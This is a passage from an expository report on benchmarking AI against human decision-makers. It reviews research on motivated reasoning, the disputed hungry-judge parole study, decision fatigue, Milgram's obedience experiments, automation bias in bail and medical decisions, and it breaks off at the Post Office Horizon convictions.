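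People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, politics made less difference among more numerate people, with a gap of 2 points in the more numerate half and 19 points in the less numerate half, though chance could explain this contrast.

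Most other studies have also not found that numeracy worsens the bias, although one team did find this in Australia. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, did not find it when they grouped 1,000 Americans by their politics, and they report that Persson and colleagues found no general effect among 3,000 people. The bias itself seems to depend on the topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans (1,114 in total) reading tables about matters such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

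The way data are presented also affects how much ideology biases people's reading of them. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed British participants a table and asked whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for extremism. Less authoritarian participants read the table correctly 73% of the time when it showed support falling and 57% when it showed support rising. Explaining the arithmetic barely reduced the bias, but in a second experiment, printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

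In their first experiment, people with more authoritarian views got the skin cream table right 68% of the time when the cream worked and only 36% when it didn't. It is hard to see a political motive for this, so some of the differences in these experiments probably have another cause.

### Motive or prior belief

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise a more basic objection, which is that researchers can assign tables at random but not people's politics, and people with different politics start with different beliefs about the facts. A Democrat who misreads the handgun table may be protecting an identity, or may find the arithmetic hard and fall back on prior beliefs. Kunda describes critics in the 1970s who made the same objection to all the evidence then available.

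Some later results support it. Yu and Opfer asked participants what they expected before showing them any data. In an unplanned analysis, numeracy helped more when the data matched those expectations. This was as true of skin cream, which few people's friendships depend on, as of handguns.

Bago and colleagues tested whether thinking harder makes people more partisan about climate change. They had some participants judge arguments within 28 seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, and let others take their time. Those with more time judged the arguments more in line with their existing beliefs about the climate. After the researchers accounted for those beliefs, extra thought did not increase the effect of party loyalty.

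Defenders of the motivated reasoning explanation can reply that participants in the table experiments only had to say what the data showed, and even a reasonable belief about handguns doesn't help in comparing 75% with 84%. This is a good reason to call the answers mistakes, but it doesn't show what caused them. Stagnaro and colleagues addressed the cause more directly by accounting for people's prior beliefs, which reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to about 8. However, a survey question measures beliefs imprecisely, so part of the remaining effect may come from prior beliefs that the question missed.

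The most convincing reply comes from an experiment that gave people a motive at random. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on standard risk scales, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Random assignment makes differences in prior belief an unlikely explanation.

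These experienced professionals were using structured scales, which should limit personal judgement. A risk score that looks mechanical can therefore reflect the leanings of the person who produced it.

### Judges and politicians

Judges may resist political motives better than other people, at least on questions of law. For *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem asked whether people who left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. In one version the people were helping migrants, and in another they were building a border fence.

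The public's answers varied with their cultural values, and the students' answers did so nearly as much, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Yet the judges were as divided by their values as everyone else on matters such as climate change and marijuana. The researchers concluded that legal training and experience protect people from this bias only when they reason about law.

This is reassuring for courts that interpret statutes, but less so for bail decisions. Whether a defendant will return to court is not a legal question, so a judge's training may offer little protection against motivated reasoning. The judges also knew they were taking part in a study. In real cases, Swiss judges from different parties differ widely in how often they grant asylum appeals, though those differences could come from values or prior beliefs as well as motives.

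In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues asked 954 elected Danish politicians to read figures on how satisfied people were with different service providers. The politicians' existing attitudes to public and private provision affected how they interpreted the figures. The researchers expected this effect to weaken when they provided more evidence, but it grew stronger.

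Making politicians explain themselves doesn't seem to help either. In many of the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others took more care and relied less on stereotypes and first impressions. But Christensen and Moynihan found in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their attitudes and less on the information. The audience may explain the difference. A judge writes for an appeal court that will look for legal mistakes, whereas a politician is used to answering to supporters who want a particular conclusion. Accountability probably improves a decision only if the people checking it care about accuracy.

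### A war crimes appeal

In all these experiments, the researchers knew, or thought they knew, what an unbiased answer would look like. The war crimes experiment that Eric Posner repeated with AI is harder to interpret.

In the original study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave about thirty American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. They independently varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant came across as likeable, which had no legal relevance. The judges treated the likeable defendant more favourably, while precedent had no detectable effect. The judges did not mention the defendant's character in their written reasons.

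In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same materials to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Changing its instructions did not make it decide more like the judges.

On one reading, the judges erred. The law required them to consider precedent and ignore personality, but they considered personality and ignored precedent. They then wrote opinions that concealed this, perhaps even from themselves, much as Kunda's theory predicts. If so, the record of human decisions is a poor standard, and a machine that agreed with the judges more often would be a worse judge.

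On the other reading, GPT-4o erred by being too literal. Courts can sometimes depart from their own earlier decisions, and experienced judges may sense that applying a rule would be unjust before they can say why. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning it applies legal rules without regard to such considerations.

The second reading is plausible for precedent but weak for sympathy. The judges were deciding whether a conviction should stand, and a pleasant person who helped to commit a war crime is as guilty as an unpleasant one, so mercy belongs in sentencing. If the judges had a good reason to treat the two defendants differently, they should have written it down so that the other side could answer it.

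The evidence is also weaker than the contrast suggests. Only about fifteen judges saw each version of the precedent, so the margin of error is roughly 35 percentage points and the researchers could have missed a substantial effect. A larger study makes this less likely. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues tested 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect any effect of precedent. But both studies used one unusual area of law, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

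Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the legal correctness of an opinion, unlike a missed court date, is intrinsically hard to measure. Anyone who scores a machine by its agreement with judges has adopted the second reading, perhaps without realising it.

### Benchmarks chosen by people with a stake

The same difficulty affects people who choose a benchmark, since they usually care about the result. A company selling a bail tool would prefer to compare it with the average judge. A judges' association would prefer a comparison with the best tenth of judges, who outperformed the tool in the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, people who favour the judge can stress needless demands for cash bail, while those who favour the score can stress new arrests. Researchers who have built careers on the failings of people or machines also have a stake in the result.

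None of them has to be dishonest. Each choice has a respectable argument behind it, and Kunda expects people to reach the conclusion they want when they can find such an argument. The weak human baselines common in AI research make motivated reasoning even easier. Similarly, officials who use a machine may follow its advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they already hold.

In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda describes, telling people that they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence. To reduce this bias, an agency should therefore choose its comparison group and outcomes, and decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error, before it has any results, as researchers do when they preregister a study.

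Hiding the labels can also help. An agency could ask its analysts to interpret a table comparing "system A" with "system B", and tell them which one is the machine only after they have written their conclusions. The table should include percentages as well as raw counts, because percentages helped the British participants so much. People who supply the reference standard should not know whose decision they are marking or who is paying for the study.

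These precautions can't settle how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one crime. The judge who detains above a 20% risk and the one who detains above 50% would still disagree. But if the agency has to publish its answer before the test, nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the winner.

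## Fatigue in human decisions

A judge with no stake in a case may still decide it badly when tired. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse or simpler. If it is true, the human baseline for a job depends partly on the time of day when someone measures it, and a machine has an advantage because it doesn't tire.

People who want machines to replace judges often cite a study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It reported that prisoners had about a 65% chance of a favourable ruling at the start of a session. The chance fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% once the judge had eaten.

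### The parole study

The data cover 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Most concerned parole requests, and the rest concerned changes such as removing a tracking device. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, heard about 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The judges rejected or postponed 64% of requests.

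Danziger and colleagues suggested that each ruling uses up some of a judge's limited mental resources, and that a depleted judge then takes the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusing does seem to be easier, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written decisions for favourable rulings were nearly twice as long. But the researchers did not measure the judges' mental state, and they accepted that they couldn't tell whether food or rest made the difference.

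The effect is suspiciously large. The psychologist Daniel Lakens objected that if hunger were this powerful, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45. Yet when Danziger and colleagues described the pattern to 16 parole board members, none recognised it. The fall to nearly zero also depends on the last few cases of each session. According to the study's supplement, the drop is about 45 points when only 80% of each session's cases are included.

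### Which prisoners came last

The researchers treated the order of cases as effectively random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this in the same year after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) recounts their objections. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer at the end of a session. Those prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

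If a board heard everyone with a lawyer first, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15% over the session even if the judge never tired. That would explain 20 points of the 65-point drop. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest cases first.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. They did not report whether it had become smaller.

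### A simulated judge who never tires

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used a simulation to show that scheduling could produce much of the drop even if cases came in random order.

1. Create 10,000 cases and give each a 36% chance of deserving a favourable ruling, as in the real data.
2. Give each case a random length from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The mean is 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for the others.
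3. Take the cases in order and add up their lengths. If the next case would bring the session to 60 minutes or more, end the session and make that case the first of the next one.
4. Work out the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session.

Even when a judge decides every case correctly, the share of favourable rulings can fall from about 45% at the start of a session towards zero at the end. Favourable rulings tend to take longer, so they are less likely to fit into the time that remains.

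| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of the cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The number of cases in a session also has an effect. An average case lasts six minutes, so an hour normally holds about ten. A judge reaches a thirteenth case only when the earlier cases were unusually short, which means most were refusals.

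The high rate at the start of a session has a related cause. A long case is more likely than a short one to run over the limit, so the cases that the judge holds over are more often favourable. Their share is roughly

(0.36 × 7.37) / (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21) = 0.44

or 44%, against 36% of all cases.

The simulation assumes that someone can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the drop disappeared. A drop of about 15 points returned when he let each ruling slightly resemble the one before and, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their main chart, left out the last 5% of each session's cases.

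Glöckner therefore estimates that time management explains a drop of between 15 and 45 points. Judges were unlikely to hold cases over to another day, so time management can't easily explain why the first prisoner of the day did so well, and some of the original effect may be real.

### New data from the same boards

Two of the original researchers and new colleagues collected 804 more rulings from the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). They kept the cases at the end of each session in the data. The chance of parole fell from 60% to around 30%, a drop about half as large as in the original study. It appeared whether or not the prisoner had a lawyer, and the researchers found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length.

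Researchers have also used the order of cases to estimate how parole affects reoffending. If a late slot lowers the chance of release for reasons unrelated to the prisoner, early and late prisoners should otherwise be alike, and any later difference between them must come from parole. On this reasoning, each one-percentage-point increase in the chance of parole cut the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points.

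By this estimate, releasing ten more prisoners would keep six of them from returning to prison, which is surprisingly many given that only about half of those who served their full term returned at all. The prisoners whose release depended on the time of day may have been unusual, or the estimate may be imprecise. The later prisoners may also have been riskier in ways that the judges could see but the data don't include. In that case the order was not random, and something other than fatigue caused part of the drop in parole. Meier and colleagues argue against this explanation because the prisoners' recorded characteristics did not vary with their position in the order.

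### Bail hearings and traffic tickets

Studies of other courts have found smaller effects. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) studied 96,318 bail decisions by 41 judges in a large, unnamed American city. The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., but mostly because the court heard different kinds of cases at different hours. After adjusting for the charge, the defendant's record and other facts, they found a drop of about 6 points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. and a similar one before dinner. The rate stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and dinner.

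Meals made no measurable difference either. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If making decisions depletes a judge's mental resources and a break restores them, the rate should have risen sharply after lunch.

*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found a clearer effect in traffic courts in Pulaski County, Arkansas. At first hearings, which typically took about a minute, judges dismissed around 30% of charges at the start of a session and under 18% at the end. Staff told the researchers that the order of cases was random. Fines did not rise during a session, although Hemrajani and Hobert had predicted a rise. The study found no effect at trials, but only 1,153 cases went to trial, so it could have missed a modest effect.

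### Swedish nurses on overlapping shifts

The most careful test comes from a telephone service in Sweden, where nurses rate how urgently callers need to see someone. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 231,076 calls. A journal approved the study plan before the researchers had access to the data.

The main comparison uses about 9,600 of those calls, from afternoons when two shifts overlapped. Morning-shift nurses had worked about six and a half hours and handled 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked a little over half an hour and handled four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, so callers were assigned to nurses largely by chance. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often give their own usual rating for that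 type of problem.

Neither prediction held. A second comparison, of about 3,800 calls before and after breaks, also showed no effect. In every test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect. The ratio is that high partly because the researchers allowed for very large effects. The morning nurses' ratings were at most about 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale.

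### Why studies disagree

Someone could easily mistake a time-of-day pattern in the Swedish data for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21% at around midnight. But people who call at midnight have different problems from those who call in the morning, and other clinics may be closed.

Many earlier studies relied on patterns of this kind. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) measured fatigue by how many patients a doctor had already seen that day. For every 15 additional patients, Australian doctors' odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by 9%, and their odds of prescribing statins, which help to prevent heart disease, fell by 22%. This may well be because tired doctors make the easier choice, but it may also be because patients with a sudden infection get the last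 appointments of the day, while those who need a routine review book ahead. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for the reason for their visit.

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as fatigue. They have blamed it for fewer operations, more antibiotics and fewer statins. Suppose that fatigue has no effect and a researcher can test ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one will look statistically significant is

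1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. Committing to a prediction in advance removes this problem, but it does nothing about callers who differ by time of day. Andersson and colleagues dealt with that by comparing nurses who were working at the same time.

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies and discussions. About 45% of the quantitative tests found a significant effect. That is far more than chance alone would produce if researchers published every result, but publication bias and differences between patients could account for many of the significant results. The review also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently.

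The parole study rests on the theory of mental depletion, which holds that self-control and hard choices draw on a limited resource. That theory has done poorly when tested. Glöckner reports that 23 laboratories tested it on 2,142 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Decision fatigue could exist without depletion, since people may still become less willing to make an effort as the day goes on. Shroff and Vamvourellis think decision fatigue does exist, despite their own results, because so many careful field studies have found it. A small effect in quick, repetitive decisions seems plausible, but the later evidence does not support one large enough to cut the parole rate from 65% to nearly zero.

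### Lack of sleep

The evidence that going without sleep impairs people is much stronger than the evidence that making many decisions does. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and on another occasion gave them alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, the participants did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in much of Europe.

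The effect of fatigue on professional decisions is harder to isolate. Junior doctors made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more, according to *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004). But *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), a later trial in six children's units, found more errors on the schedule without long shifts. Each doctor on that schedule had more patients to look after, which may have outweighed the benefit of sleep.

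The evidence that fatigue affects judges' decisions is thin. Meier and colleagues cite a study that used the change to daylight saving time to argue that sleepy judges rule more harshly, but Chatziathanasiou includes research on sleepiness and sentencing among work with methodological problems.

### Watching for rare errors

Attention also declines when people watch for something that seldom happens. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial one step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened only occasionally. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 75% after that.

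The watchers had made hardly any decisions, so this was not decision fatigue. Their task resembles supervising a machine that is nearly always right. If the machine makes 100 errors, a supervisor who catches 85% of them misses 15, and one who catches 75% misses 25. This is one reason to limit how long supervisors work without a break.

The decline does not appear in every job. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with breast scans from nearly 1.2 million women in England, described in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*. Two people read each batch of scans. In half the batches, the second reader went through them in a different order, so that the two readers would not both be tired for the same scans. Changing the order made no difference to how many cancers they found, and readers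 did not find fewer as they worked through a batch.

Cancer was rare, like the signals in Mackworth's task, with fewer than one case per hundred women. But the readers worked at their own pace and had to make a decision about every scan, while his watchers could only wait. Someone who has to judge each of a machine's outputs may therefore stay more alert than someone who waits for an alarm.

### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

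By October 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,415 citations of the parole study. Chatziathanasiou found that writers on AI in law often cite it in response to worries about biased algorithms. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, replied that people are biased too and that judges decide far less favourably just before lunch.

Chatziathanasiou objects that this makes the courts look worse than they are, so almost any machine seems like an improvement. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it might have taken on new risks without fixing a real problem. Exaggeration can also damage trust in judges. Far-right populists in Germany have used the study to call for less money for judges and harsher sentences.

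He goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. Glöckner did not rule out a smaller one, and Meier and colleagues later reported one. But his advice still holds, because a court whose judges do tire could try shorter sessions or more breaks, which are cheaper than AI, and check whether they help. The lunch results from the bail courts give some reason to doubt that they would.

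Supporters of automation can make their case without the hungry judge study. Shroff and Vamvourellis found that judges' release rates in bail cases with identical recorded characteristics had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points, so a defendant's chances depended more on the judge than on the time of day. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the risk score they overrode, and no one has attributed that to hunger. Chatziathanasiou accepts that judges can be biased and that software may help.

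These failings are better reasons to consider a machine, but someone still has to show that the machine does better in the same respect. Hunger can't affect Jev, the decision model Imperatrice and colleagues tested, but the order of its options changed its choices.

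## Deference to authority and to machines

Deference means adopting someone else's judgement in place of one's own. It is often sensible, since nobody can check everything and the other person may know more. But it complicates any comparison of people with machines. If a judge only agrees to what the prosecutor asks for in a bail case, the decision is still recorded as the judge's, and a machine whose decision matches it has matched the prosecutor's judgement.

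Deference also weakens human checks on machines. Suppose a machine wrongly decides 10% of cases, and an official working alone also gets 10% wrong, with no connection between their mistakes. Both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If the official copies the machine in 80% of cases and thinks independently about the rest, both will be wrong in

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

of cases. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argues that they take for granted that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

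### Milgram's experiments

The most famous evidence on deference comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), which tested obedience to a person. Milgram recruited 40 men for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", who was strapped to a chair in the next room. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a fake shock generator, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four replies to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

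In Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went on to 450 volts, and the other 14 stopped after giving a shock of between 300 and 375 volts. Psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted that 1.2% of participants would go on to 450 volts.

The 65% applies to one version of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum shock. Participants overwhelmingly refused when two other people refused first, according to Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. Another Scientific American article reports that the share who continued to the maximum fell to 40% when the teacher sat in the same room as the learner.

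Ethics committees would not allow Milgram's full procedure today, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud in the version Burger copied. In his main condition, 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's original. Of Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts, 79% went to the end. If the same proportion had done so in Burger's study, which he ran in 2006, about 55% of his participants would have gone to the end (0.79 × 0.70).

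Some of Milgram's participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) found that in 18 of 23 versions, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. But participants reported their beliefs afterwards, when those who had gone furthest had the most reason to claim doubts. Disbelief can't explain the result of *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, in which only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed orders to give someone real, though much milder, shocks.

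### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought that people under orders stop feeling responsible for what they do. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue instead that participants continued with his experiment because they identified with the scientific project. They tended to go on when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when told they had no choice. Obedience was also lower when Milgram ran the study in commercial premises instead of at Yale.

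Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram's explanation. They argue that a polite request from an authority can work as an order, and that the experimenter's last reply failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test.

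Recordings of the original sessions are also evidence against Haslam and Reicher's view. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes Kaposi and Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. None of the fully obedient participants followed the memory test's procedure throughout. They broke its rules in 48% of the steps up the shock scale, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who eventually refused had broken the rules in 31% of their steps. People committed to the science should have taken more care over the test, though stress might explain some of the lapses.

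The dispute over why people obey matters for oversight. If they obey because they believe in a project, an agency's most committed staff may be the worst at stopping a faulty system. If they obey because they feel someone else is responsible, making them personally answerable may help.

Milgram's results are only indirect evidence about officials. His participants did something that many of them plainly thought was wrong, under pressure from an experimenter in the room. A judge, by contrast, outranks the prosecutor and can take the prosecutor's advice without distress.

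### Judges who follow prosecutors

Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, studied how judges in felony courts set bail. When the judges decided invented cases, they seemed to care most about the defendant's ties to the area and criminal record. But when the researchers then analysed real hearings, the judges appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

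A human baseline built from the invented cases would therefore have understated the prosecutor's influence. In a later paper, *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1985), the same researchers concluded that decision-makers in criminal justice are often wrong about which policies guide their decisions. So asking judges whether they defer is unlikely to give a reliable answer.

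*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) found that a simple rule predicted bail decisions in two British courts better than a model that weighed all the relevant facts. The judges were "passing the buck" by relying on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, which were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. A defendant's file might therefore show several authorities in agreement when most had just gone along with the first.

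Agreement alone doesn't prove deference, because a judge and a prosecutor who both react to a serious charge will often agree without either copying the other. Prosecutors may also have useful information about the strength of the case, which could affect a defendant's motive to flee, as Phillips (2005) notes in *Prosecutors' Bail Requests and the CJA Release Recommendation*, a brief for the New York City Criminal Justice Agency. The agency's earlier research had found that prosecutors' requests influenced judges more than its own recommendations, which were explicitly based on the risk of missing court. Phillips suspected that the requests had more to do with the likelihood of conviction and a severe sentence than with that risk, in which case judges were deferring to prosecutors' expertise on a different question.

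The records are still useful as evidence of what defendants did after release, such as whether they came back to court, regardless of how the judge reached the decision. But the judges' decisions are a poor reference standard for a machine, since they may reproduce the habits of the local prosecutor's office.

### Following a machine against the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person not to. Someone may act on a false alarm, or overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. A person with no evidence against a machine's wrong answer may have had good reason to accept it, so researchers test for the bias by giving people wrong advice together with information that could reveal the mistake.

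In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Language models can mislead professionals in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole gap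 came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but it suggests that training in using AI does not fully protect doctors from bad advice.

Public officials may defer less to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, which they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert in any of the experiments, the first with 605 people, the second with 904 and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

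These experiments tested whether people give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. They do not rule out that people trust both experts and algorithms too much. If an office replaces an expert's report with a score, staff might scrutinise the score as little as they did the report.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to act on an unfavorable prediction when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

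Selective adherence can lead to unfair decisions even when the tool itself is fair. Suppose a tool flags 10% of innocent claimants in each of two groups, and officials act on 90% of these false flags in one group but 50% in the other. Then 9% of innocent claimants in the first group lose their benefit, compared with 5% in the second. An auditor who examined only the tool would miss this disparity.

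The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the officials may also have been careful because they recognised what the study was about, or the earlier result may not apply to professionals.

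Court figures from New York are consistent with selective adherence. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), the city's risk tool recommended release for 87% of Black defendants and 85% of white ones. But in violent felony cases, judges released 26% of Black defendants without conditions and 43% of white ones. The cases within that category may have differed in seriousness, so the figures don't prove that judges followed the tool selectively.

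### Kentucky judges and the fear of blame

People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them if things go wrong. Albright (2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges usually decided in a few minutes by telephone. A court officer could tell the judge whether a points formula rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law left the formula unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

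Before the law, judges required no money in about 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points, but the rate for high-risk defendants did not rise in the same way.

Albright also compared defendants just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to require no money just below the line than just above it. But there had already been a gap of 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". The recommendation therefore accounts for

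12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2

points. Judges required no money in only 16% of cases just above the line, so this is an increase of about 40%.

One complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30–40%. In a further check, lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a formula.

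Since the recommendation told judges little new about risk, Albright attributes the change to blame. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of absconding or offending if released without money bail, and counts the resulting blame as a harm of 10. The expected harm from leniency is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the judge demands money, there is a 50% chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which the judge counts as a harm of 3. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation reduces the blame from 10 to 7, the expected harm from leniency falls to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant without money bail.

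The explanation fits bail decisions, where only mistaken releases are discovered. Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?* that, with the law in place, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

But Albright inferred this motive from the results and did not measure it. Judges may instead have accepted that an elected legislature is entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, which would be proper deference to authority. Or they may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, though a reason as short as "flight risk" was enough. Judges also often departed from the recommendation, and even after the law they still demanded money from more than half of the defendants it covered.

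Overriding a tool can also expose a decision-maker to more blame. If a tool recommends detention, a judge who releases the defendant takes a greater personal risk than if there had been no tool. An agency that wants overseers to use their own judgement therefore has to consider what happens to them when they override the machine and turn out to be wrong.

### The Horizon convictions

In Britain, the law encouraged courts to trust computers. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the system caused it to report shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office brought prosecutions for theft or false accounting against many of the people who ran the branches. Courts in the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

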